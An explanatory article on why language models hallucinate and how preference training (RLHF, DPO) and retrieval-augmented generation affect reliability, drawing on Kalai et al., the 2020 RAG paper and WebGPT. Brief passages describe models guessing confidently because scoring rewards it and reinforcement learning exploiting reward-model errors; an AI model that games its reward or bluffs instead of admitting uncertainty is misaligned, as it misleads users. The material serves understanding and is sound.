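# Retrieval-augmented generation and preference training: what each contributes to reliable answers, and where grounding still fails

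## How preference training and retrieval change a model's answers

A large language model writes text one word at a time, computing the probability of every possible next word and picking one of the likelier ones. Apart from chance, its output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training, and on the text in its input. Developers who want more reliable answers can change either. Preference training adjusts the weights so that the model produces answers that people prefer, or that a model of their preferences rates highly. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds documents fetched for each question to the input before the model answers. Assistants that search the web usually combine the two. This reduces false answers but does not eliminate them, partly because of how models learn facts.

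### Stored facts and fluent falsehoods

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its weights until it predicts each next word well across a vast collection of text. The weights come to store many facts, which researchers call parametric knowledge because weights are also known as parameters. The collection ends at a date called the training cutoff. For OpenAI's GPT-5 that date is September 2024, so pretraining taught the model nothing about later events. Coverage also thins out before the cutoff, earlier for some subjects than for others, and many older facts are missing.

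Language models usually give an answer even when they lack the information to get it right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the evidence is usually called a hallucination.

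Pretraining text doesn't label statements as true or false. The model learns only the regularities of fluent language, which works very well for spelling and matching brackets because they follow rules, but birthdays follow no rule. A model can learn that a date belongs after "was born on", and if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, it will still produce a date.

Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Let $E$ be the set of plausible false statements and $V$ the set of valid ones, which includes "I don't know". Any language model can serve as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Then test that judge on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and write $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ for its rate of mistakes. The share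 of false statements that the model itself writes obeys

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities at that threshold differ from the frequencies in the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero. So a freshly pretrained model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones, even if every sentence in its training data was true.

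How often a model gets a fact wrong depends on how often that fact appears in its training data. In a simplified setting where facts are random and independent, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect wrong answers on at least about 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because those appear throughout the data. *PhantomBench* (2026) reviews studies that also suggest a model is more likely to fabricate something about a concept the rarer that concept is in pretraining data.

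Rarity does not fully explain hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also present the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, but they acknowledge that models are notorious for inventing book and paper titles, even though titles appear repeatedly in training text. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

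### Why abstaining loses points

A finished product can avoid stating falsehoods by abstaining, which means writing "I don't know" or asking for more information. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They explain why real models abstain so little by comparing them to students taking exams.

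Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has a guess with a 20% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the guess wins. Now let a wrong answer cost 3 points. The same guess earns $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 3 = -2.2$ on average, and abstaining still earns 0. With a penalty of $L$, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p - (1-p)L$, which is above zero only when

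$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With no penalty, any guess is worth making.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short article for general readers, gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below show the results of applying the scoring rule to those figures.

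| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Average score, no penalty | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Average score, penalty of 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |

On accuracy alone o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, with nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". An experiment in the *Nature* article tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard cut wrong answers for all four models, but it also cut accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 in Gemini's case, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected it. Once the questions stated the scoring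 rule, a version of the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero even when told in advance that the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3, which is worse than leaving every question blank.

The experiment shows what scoreboards reward. It is plausible that scoreboards have also shaped the habits of particular models, but Kalai and colleagues did not test this by retraining a model under different grading. The incentive to guess applies equally to models with search, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still favors a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

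### Preference training, step by step

Benchmarks influence which model a company ships, but the signal that adjusts the model's weights usually comes at least partly from comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure for training on these comparisons, then proposes a shorter one.

Developers start with a pretrained model and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The resulting model then writes two answers to the same question $x$, and a person marks the better one. Call the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. To turn such choices into numbers, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that people pick the higher-scoring answer more often but not always. The Bradley-Terry model, a common statistical model of paired comparisons, makes this exact:

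$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

How often people choose one answer over the other depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, they are equally likely to choose either answer. With a gap of 1, they choose the answer with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%.

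Nobody can observe the hidden rewards, so developers train a second network to estimate them. This is the reward model, a model that learns from preference judgments to score answers. Its training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The loss is small when the reward model puts the preferred answer well above the rejected one.

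The language model now practices against these scores. In the notation of the field it is a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that weights $\theta$ give to answer $y$, and training looks for the weights that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The first part is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model would drift toward strange answers that score well, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it was trained on. Developers optimize the whole expression by reinforcement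 learning, in which the model repeatedly writes answers, receives scores and updates its weights. This is why the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The procedure needs several networks and a good deal of tuning, and a bad reward model can spoil the result, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. The best possible policy for the objective above has a known form:

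$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

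The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same question, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it drops out. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the language model and its reference copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

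For one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the model equals its reference before training and both ratios are 1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference inside the brackets becomes $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$ and the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

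In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. None of these tasks measures factual recall.

### What comparisons teach, and what documents add

In standard preference training, a labeler compares two answers that the model wrote, so training on them raises or lowers the probability of answers the model could already produce. Rafailov and colleagues similarly describe the purpose as selecting desired behavior from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities. They give the example of a misconception that half of all people share, which a model should recognize but should not assert in half of its answers about it.

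Comparisons therefore suit qualities that a labeler can recognize on sight, such as tone, length, and whether the answer followed the instruction. They can also teach a model to abstain, if labelers prefer "I don't know" to a wrong guess. They are used in refusal training, the part of post-training (everything after pretraining) that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. And they can make a model more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This is consistent with preference training selecting among answers the model can already produce, because the weights probably hold both a common misconception and its correction, and training only has to favor the correction.

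Preference comparisons are an inefficient way to teach a model facts it lacks. If neither answer contains a person's correct birthday, choosing between them doesn't teach the model the date. Even under ideal conditions, a comparison carries at most one bit of information, while identifying one date among 365 takes about eight and a half bits. Labelers would therefore have to look up the birthday and make at least nine well-chosen comparisons, and they would have to repeat the process for any fact that later changed. Developers can instead train the model directly on sentences that state the new facts, each of which carries far more information than a comparison. However, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024, in work that Kalai and colleagues cite, that fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

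According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), labelers often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the reward model learns this bias. A labeler who can't check "30 September" may well rate it above "I don't know". Preference training can then push a model toward guessing, just as right-or-wrong grading does, though how strongly depends on the labelers and their instructions.

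In the notation $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ above, preference training changes the weights $\theta$, while retrieval adds passages to the input $x$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. A retriever ranks documents by their relevance to the question, and the system copies the best passages into the context, which is the text the model receives at answer time. A new page can inform an answer the day it is written, and replacing the page can change the next answer without any training, as the 2020 system that gave RAG its name demonstrated. The effect lasts only while the passages stay in the input. Whether the model uses, ignores or misreads a passage still depends on its training, including preference training.

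### Accurate answers and supported answers

When a model has a document in its input, its answer can be right in two senses. The answer is accurate if it is true, and supported, or grounded, if the supplied or cited document backs it, even if the document is wrong. For example, if the document gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" is supported but inaccurate, because the capital is Canberra.

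| | The document supports the answer | The document does not support the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | An encyclopedia entry names Canberra as the capital. The model answers "Canberra". | A page about the Sydney Opera House mentions no capital. The model answers "Canberra". |
| Not accurate | A careless travel blog calls Sydney the capital. The model answers "Sydney". | The page about the Opera House mentions no capital. The model answers "Melbourne". |

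*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* follows a common division of hallucinations into factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the instructions or the supplied context. In that scheme, an "extrinsic" hallucination is one that the context can neither confirm nor refute, whereas Kalai and colleagues use the same word for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Hallucination rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

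The Australian examples also show two situations that cause trouble for RAG. The first is a knowledge conflict, in which a retrieved document disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge or with another document. The travel blog creates one, since any current model has surely learned that Canberra is the capital. The second is a lack of sufficient context, which means the retrieved text doesn't contain enough information to give a definite, plausible answer to the question. The page about the Opera House is insufficient, so the model has to abstain or fall back on its weights. Sufficient context can still be false, as with the travel blog, which gives a definite, plausible answer that is wrong.

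Longer answers can mix several cells of the table in one paragraph, so evaluators check them claim by claim. Take the answer "Canberra is the capital of Australia, lies inland and has five million inhabitants". An evaluator splits it into three claims and compares each with the encyclopedia entry. If the entry gives the city's status and location but no population, two of the three claims have support. Where an answer attaches a citation to each sentence, the comparison is with the cited page, and a claim fails if that page does not back it, even when some other page would. Whether the claims are true takes a separate check against better evidence. (Canberra has roughly half a million people.)

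Checking claims against their sources by hand is slow, so the judge is usually a language model, which makes errors. It may pass a claim that is familiar from its training even though the source never states it, or overlook a qualification in the source. Splitting an answer into separate claims can also cause errors when a claim loses a condition given in the previous sentence. Kalai and colleagues point to a related weakness in benchmarks. Language models grade the answers in four of the ten they examined, and may occasionally mark a wrong answer as correct. Anyone who publishes a support rate from an automatic judge should therefore also report how often that judge agrees with people who checked the same claims.

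## The 2020 RAG model: updating knowledge by replacing the documents

Lewis, Perez and colleagues at Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University built the system that gave RAG its name, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They wanted a model whose factual knowledge people could inspect and revise, which is hard when the facts are spread across the weights. They put the facts in a searchable copy of Wikipedia and trained a fairly small language model to use it when answering. The model had no preference training, so its results show what retrieval contributes without it.

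### From a question to an answer

The researchers took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut every article into passages of 100 words, 21 million in all. A network called the passage encoder turned each passage into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that represents the passage's meaning. These vectors make up the index.

When a question $x$ arrives, a question encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The retriever then scores each passage $z$ by the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. If $\mathbf{q}(x)$ is the question's vector and $\mathbf{d}(z)$ the passage's, the retriever gives the passage the probability

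$$p_\eta(z \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)} .$$

For example, if each vector had two numbers, the question (1, 2) would score 5 against the passage (3, 1) and 1 against the passage (1, 0), so the first passage would be $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as the second. Comparing a question with all 21 million vectors would be slow, so the system follows links between neighboring vectors and usually finds the best matches after checking a small part of the index.

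The generator, a language model called BART with about 400 million weights, receives the question joined to one retrieved passage and computes the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word). The system repeats this for each of the top $k$ passages and combines the results. Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. RAG-Sequence gives an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the probability

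$$p_{\text{Seq}}(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}),$$

and RAG-Token gives it

$$p_{\text{Tok}}(y \mid x) \approx \prod_i \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}).$$

RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer given each passage, then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to passages the retriever ranks highly. RAG-Token averages over the passages at each token, so one passage can supply the beginning of an answer and another the end.

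The difference matters when no single passage contains the whole answer. Suppose the answer should name two Hemingway novels, and two equally ranked passages each mention a different one. Treat each title as one token, and assume the generator gives a title probability 0.8 when the passage mentions it and 0.1 otherwise. RAG-Sequence gives the full answer a probability of $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. RAG-Token gives it $0.45 \times 0.45 \approx 0.20$.

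Training on question-answer pairs adjusted the weights to make the right answers more probable under these formulas. This also trained the retriever, because passages that made the right answer more likely gained probability. This stage used no labels for useful passages, but the retriever had already been trained on labeled ones. The researchers trained the question encoder and the generator but froze the passage encoder, because changing it would have meant recomputing all 21 million vectors.

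### Scores against models without retrieval

Google's T5 was the natural comparison because it answered the same questions from its weights alone. The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA (Wikipedia test set) | WebQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5, 11 billion weights | 34.5 | 50.1 | 37.4 |
| The same T5 with extra pretraining on names and dates | 36.6 | 60.5 | 44.7 |
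| RAG-Token | 44.1 | 66.1 | 45.5 |
| RAG-Sequence | 44.5 | 68.0 | 45.2 |

RAG's three networks have 626 million weights in total, about one-eighteenth as many as the large T5. A T5 of comparable size, with 770 million, scored 28.9 on Natural Questions. BART and T5 were pretrained differently, so retrieval may not account for the whole gap, and on WebQuestions RAG leads the better T5 by less than one point. But without the passages, it would be hard to explain how a much smaller model leads by eight points on Natural Questions.

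In a second test, people compared quiz clues written by RAG-Token with clues from BART without retrieval. They judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of 452 pairs and BART's in 7.1%.

### Swapping the index

To show that they could update the model without retraining it, Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between the two Wikipedia copies and used the template "Who is {position}?" to write a question about each, such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The model answered each question once with each index, using the same weights both times.

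| | With the 2016 index | With the 2018 index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct for the 2016 leaders | 70% | 12% |
| Correct for the 2018 leaders | 4% | 68% |

Only the documents changed between the columns, so they must have caused the difference. With 82 questions, the gap between 70% and 68% could easily be chance, but the fall from 68% to 4% is far too large for that. The experiment shows that a model can give current answers about facts that changed after its training if someone supplies current text. It also shows that the index must be kept up to date, because with two-year-old documents the model got almost all of these questions wrong.

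The 12% is probably due to encyclopedia articles from 2018 still mentioning the previous president. The 2016 versions couldn't include a successor who hadn't yet taken office.

Even with the matching index, about three answers in ten were wrong, on short questions about prominent people whom Wikipedia covers well, so the result doesn't show that fresh documents make answers reliable. Each index was also a snapshot from a single date, whereas companies and public bodies usually keep old and new pages side by side, and the inner product doesn't favor the newer one. BART is also tiny by current standards, and a large model with stronger parametric knowledge of the old president might not follow the new page so readily.

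### What developers have changed since

A pipeline of 2025 or 2026 still retrieves and then generates, but its parts are mostly different.

Developers now call the passages chunks and often make them longer. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's document search service, gives a default of 800 tokens, with 400 shared between neighboring chunks so that a sentence cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. Splitting can also remove information that a reader needs. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, a 2024 post, gives the example of a chunk that reports 3% revenue growth "over the previous quarter" but names neither the company nor the quarter. To address this, Anthropic has a language model write a short note placing each chunk in its document, then indexes the note with the chunk. In the company's own tests, the share of relevant chunks missing from the top 20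 search results fell from 5.7% to 3.7%. Adding keyword search lowered it to 2.9%, and also adding reranking, described below, lowered it to 1.9%.

Keyword search is older than embeddings and fails on different queries. OpenAI gives the example "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing shares no words with the question, yet its embedding is the closest of three candidates, while simple word overlap favors a sentence about eating moon cake. Keyword search can work better for a query such as "Error code TS-999". Anthropic notes that an embedding may lead to general material on error codes, while a keyword method looks for the exact string. The usual keyword method, BM25, scores a document by the query words it contains, gives rare words more weight and corrects for document length. The 2020 experiments had already suggested that both methods were useful. Replacing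 RAG's trained retriever with BM25 cut its score on Natural Questions from 44.0 to 31.8 but slightly improved its fact-checking, where the claims contain many names.

Most pipelines now run both searches and merge the two rankings. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for abstention, uses a common formula called reciprocal rank fusion, in which a chunk $c$ scores

$$\sum_{l} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_l(c)}$$

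over the lists $l$ that contain it. A chunk in third place on both lists gets $2/63 \approx 0.032$, and a chunk in first place on one list and missing from the other gets $1/61 \approx 0.016$. Agreement between the methods therefore counts for more than a single top rank.

A reranker then reads the question together with each remaining candidate and scores the pair. This is more precise than comparing two vectors computed separately, but far too slow to run on millions of documents. Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, measured what each stage adds on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents.

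| Retrieval method | Right document among the top five |
| --- | --- |
| Embeddings alone | 58.7% |
| BM25 alone | 64.4% |
| Both, merged by rank | 69.5% |
| Both, then a reranker on the top 50 | 81.6% |

Financial questions often contain company names and reporting periods, which favors BM25, so the order of the first two rows may not hold for other kinds of questions. The study's reranking results are also puzzling. With 20 candidates instead of 50, the right document was in the top five for only 45.8% of questions, worse than with no reranking. Akarsu and colleagues attribute this to right documents missing from the 20, but their merged search already had the right document in its top ten for 80% of questions.

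The last component to change is the generator. Lewis and colleagues trained theirs together with the question encoder, whereas developers today usually give the chunks to a general-purpose model that was not trained with their retriever. For example, *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline that joins five chunks into one prompt and gives it to GPT-5. The prompt includes an instruction to answer from the context, or to state that the answer cannot be determined if the context is insufficient. How well the model follows that instruction depends largely on post-training, so the pipeline relies on preference training as well as retrieval.

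Many pipelines also search more than once. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* documented a tool, since scheduled for shutdown, that rewrote the user's question and split complicated ones into parallel searches. Other systems check the first results and search again if they look poor. The evidence for repeated searching is mixed. Akarsu and colleagues tested a version in which a language model graded five documents from the merged search and, if none was clearly relevant, rewrote the query and searched again. It retried 63% of the questions. The right document ended up in the top five 65.8% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the merged search alone, so the retries seem to have lost more of the right documents than they found.

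Repeated search makes more sense when a question needs several facts, because the first result may supply a name to search for next. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) describes cases where a second search recovered the right answer. But always merging keyword and embedding search scored 1.8 points higher than the full pipeline, which chose a search method for each question. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), a study at a scientific facility, found that recall (the share of relevant material retrieved) depended mainly on retrieval and reranking. Any gain from components that plan further searches appeared limited. Some developers train the model itself to issue searches, as OpenAI did with WebGPT.

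### Where the pipeline loses the answer

A small calculation separates failures of search from failures of reading. Let $r$ be the chance that the needed evidence reaches the context, $a$ the model's accuracy when it does, and $m$ its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{correct} = r \cdot a + (1-r) \cdot m .$$

If $r = 0.85$, $a = 0.92$ and $m = 0.25$, the share of correct answers is $0.85 \times 0.92 + 0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.782 + 0.0375$, or about 82%. Of the 18% that are wrong, about 11 points come from missing evidence and 7 from evidence the model had but failed to use. Accuracy would rise to about 89% with a perfect reader and the same retriever, or to 92% with a perfect retriever and the same reader.

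If a question needs two separate passages and the pipeline finds each independently with probability 0.85, $r$ drops to 0.72 and the share of correct answers drops to 73%.

$m$ comes mostly from knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The 2020 model answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Replacing 0.25 with 0.118 in the example gives 80%. A model may also abstain when the evidence is missing, which Google later tested.

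#### Evidence that never arrives

The fast search through the index can miss a close match, but developers can detect this by comparing its results with those of an exhaustive search. *VecDBLens* (2026), a framework for diagnosing vector databases, treats the exhaustive result as the upper limit for the faster search. If the embedding has placed a passage far from its question, no faster index can consistently retrieve it.

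That ceiling can be low. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like. Each of 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and exactly two profiles match. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the matching profiles in their top 100. BM25 scored nearly perfectly because the query and the matching profiles share a word. The researchers then replaced the liked things with synonyms in a version with 46 profiles, and BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one embedding model. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when given the original 46 profiles and all the queries at once.

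Weller and colleagues explain the failure partly by geometry. Suppose that for every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$, some question should rank exactly that set on top, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$ between the scores of the right and wrong documents. Each set then needs its own question vector, and these vectors must keep a minimum distance from one another. A space with few dimensions has room for only so many of them, so for vectors of length one the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

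$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, retrieving any 1,000 documents out of a million takes at least 3,296 dimensions, and large search systems typically use fewer than 1,000 dimensions. A pipeline that needs ten passages is much less constrained, because the lower bound is only 90 dimensions even with ten billion documents.

The theorem is sound, but it explains little of LIMIT's difficulty. It requires only three dimensions for the 46 profiles, and Weller and colleagues found vectors that solved that version in 12, yet real models with thousands of dimensions still failed. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) argues from theory that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the size of the data.

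A later experiment suggests that the problem is the question encoder instead. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the stored passage vectors fixed and computed a vector for each question that ranked the right passages as high as possible. These vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right passages on nearly all of 20 datasets, while actual question encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, one encoder retrieved all the right passages for the questions it had trained on, but only 6.8% for new ones.

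The 95% is a generous upper limit, because the computation used the right answers, and with hundreds of dimensions there is often a vector that singles out a few chosen passages. Still, it shows that the passages could be found and that the encoders had not learned to produce the query vectors that would find them. A model that stores a separate vector for each token, and so can match individual words, reached 99.8% on the new LIMIT questions after the same kind of fine-tuning. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some ranking tasks a single vector must be exponentially larger than a set of vectors that does the same job. These results are a good reason to keep keyword search and a reranker alongside embeddings in ordinary pipelines.

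#### Evidence that the model fails to use

Finding the right document doesn't guarantee the right answer. When Akarsu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the correct financial document, it produced the right number for only 35% of questions, compared with 28% using the merged search. The benchmark's creators had reported 72–79% with the correct document supplied, so differences in models, prompts or scoring probably explain much of the low figure. Even at 79%, more than a fifth of the answers were wrong.

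A longer context can itself reduce accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and inserted irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. They checked separately whether the model could recite the evidence word for word. At 30,000 tokens, a small Llama 3.1 model could do so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank space, and when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler.

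The size of the loss varied widely between models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost one point on the multiple-choice problems and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6, though Claude's loss may have more to do with the strange input than with its length. These models date from around 2024, and newer ones may cope better. Having the model copy out the relevant evidence before answering from the copy was a partial remedy, raising GPT-4o's results on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%.

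Developers therefore face a trade-off when they choose how many chunks to pass to the model. Twenty chunks of 800 tokens come to 16,000 tokens, well within the range where Du and colleagues measured losses. But Anthropic got better results with 20 chunks than with 5 or 10 in its 2024 tests. In the worked example, suppose that extra chunks raise $r$ from 0.85 to 0.90. If the model reads the longer context equally well, correct answers rise from 82% to 85%. If $a$ falls from 0.92 to 0.86, correct answers drop to 80% despite the better retrieval.

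## WebGPT and GopherCite: training a model to search and quote its sources

In most of the pipelines above, developers fix the search procedure and a general-purpose model reads the results. OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite were among the first systems trained for these tasks using human preferences. WebGPT learned to run its own searches, and GopherCite learned to support each answer with a passage copied from a web page. Both teams measured the effect of each training stage, so their results show how much preference training helps a model that already has documents.

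### WebGPT's browser and training stages

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions. It replies with one command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll or quote a passage. The browser stores each quoted passage with its page title and domain. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit (100 actions in the tests), it receives the question again with the stored quotes and writes an answer that cites them.

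OpenAI couldn't train Bing the way Lewis and colleagues had trained their retriever, so it trained the model to use Bing better. Nearly all the training questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for plain explanations and get answers about a paragraph long.

GPT-3 couldn't use the browser's commands without training, so contractors first answered about 6,000 questions in a graphical version of the same browser, taking around 15 minutes per question. The researchers then trained the model to imitate their commands.

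Labelers then compared pairs of answers about 21,500 times, and roughly 16,000 of those comparisons were used to train a reward model. They judged whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, which is much easier to do consistently than judging whether it is true. Even so, two labelers agreed only 73% of the time.

The researchers used the reward model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for drifting from the imitation model. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model researches and answers the same question $n$ times and the system returns the answer with the highest reward score. This method requires no further training. The largest version used 64 attempts per question.

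| Comparison | Share won by the system named first |
| --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning against imitation alone | 58% |
| Best of 64 against imitation alone | 68% |
| Best of 64 against the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 against the highest-voted Reddit answer | 69% |

All the models and people in the first three rows had the browser, so retrieval can't explain those differences. The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how good imitation was by itself. The system with reward-model selection won 68% of comparisons with the imitation model, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.75, and 56% with the human demonstrators, a gap of about 0.24. That puts the imitation model about 0.51 below the demonstrators, so it would win only about 37% of comparisons with them. The percentages come from separate sets of comparisons, so this is only an estimate, but it suggests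 that selection by the reward model raised the system from below the human demonstrators to slightly above them.

The Reddit figure is harder to interpret. For that test, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and hired new labelers with minimal instructions. But Reddit answers are often low-effort, and the labelers may still have recognized them by their style.

Reinforcement learning added little when the system was already picking the best of 64 answers, and the final system didn't use it. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. With 64 attempts, the system visits many more websites, and the reward model can evaluate the results in hindsight. Reinforcement learning also makes the model's answers less varied and tends to exploit the reward model's errors.

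### WebGPT on questions that invite false answers

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. WebGPT's answers to these questions were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It beat GPT-3 on both measures but fell short of human performance. We can't tell from this comparison whether the improvement came from the documents or the preference training, because plain GPT-3 had neither.

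The two models also differed in how often they answered. With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which counts as true but uninformative. WebGPT almost always gave an answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you might cut yourself. But it also stated that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought, because it had relied on a bad source. Nakano and colleagues think training on ELI5 had not prepared it for questions like these.

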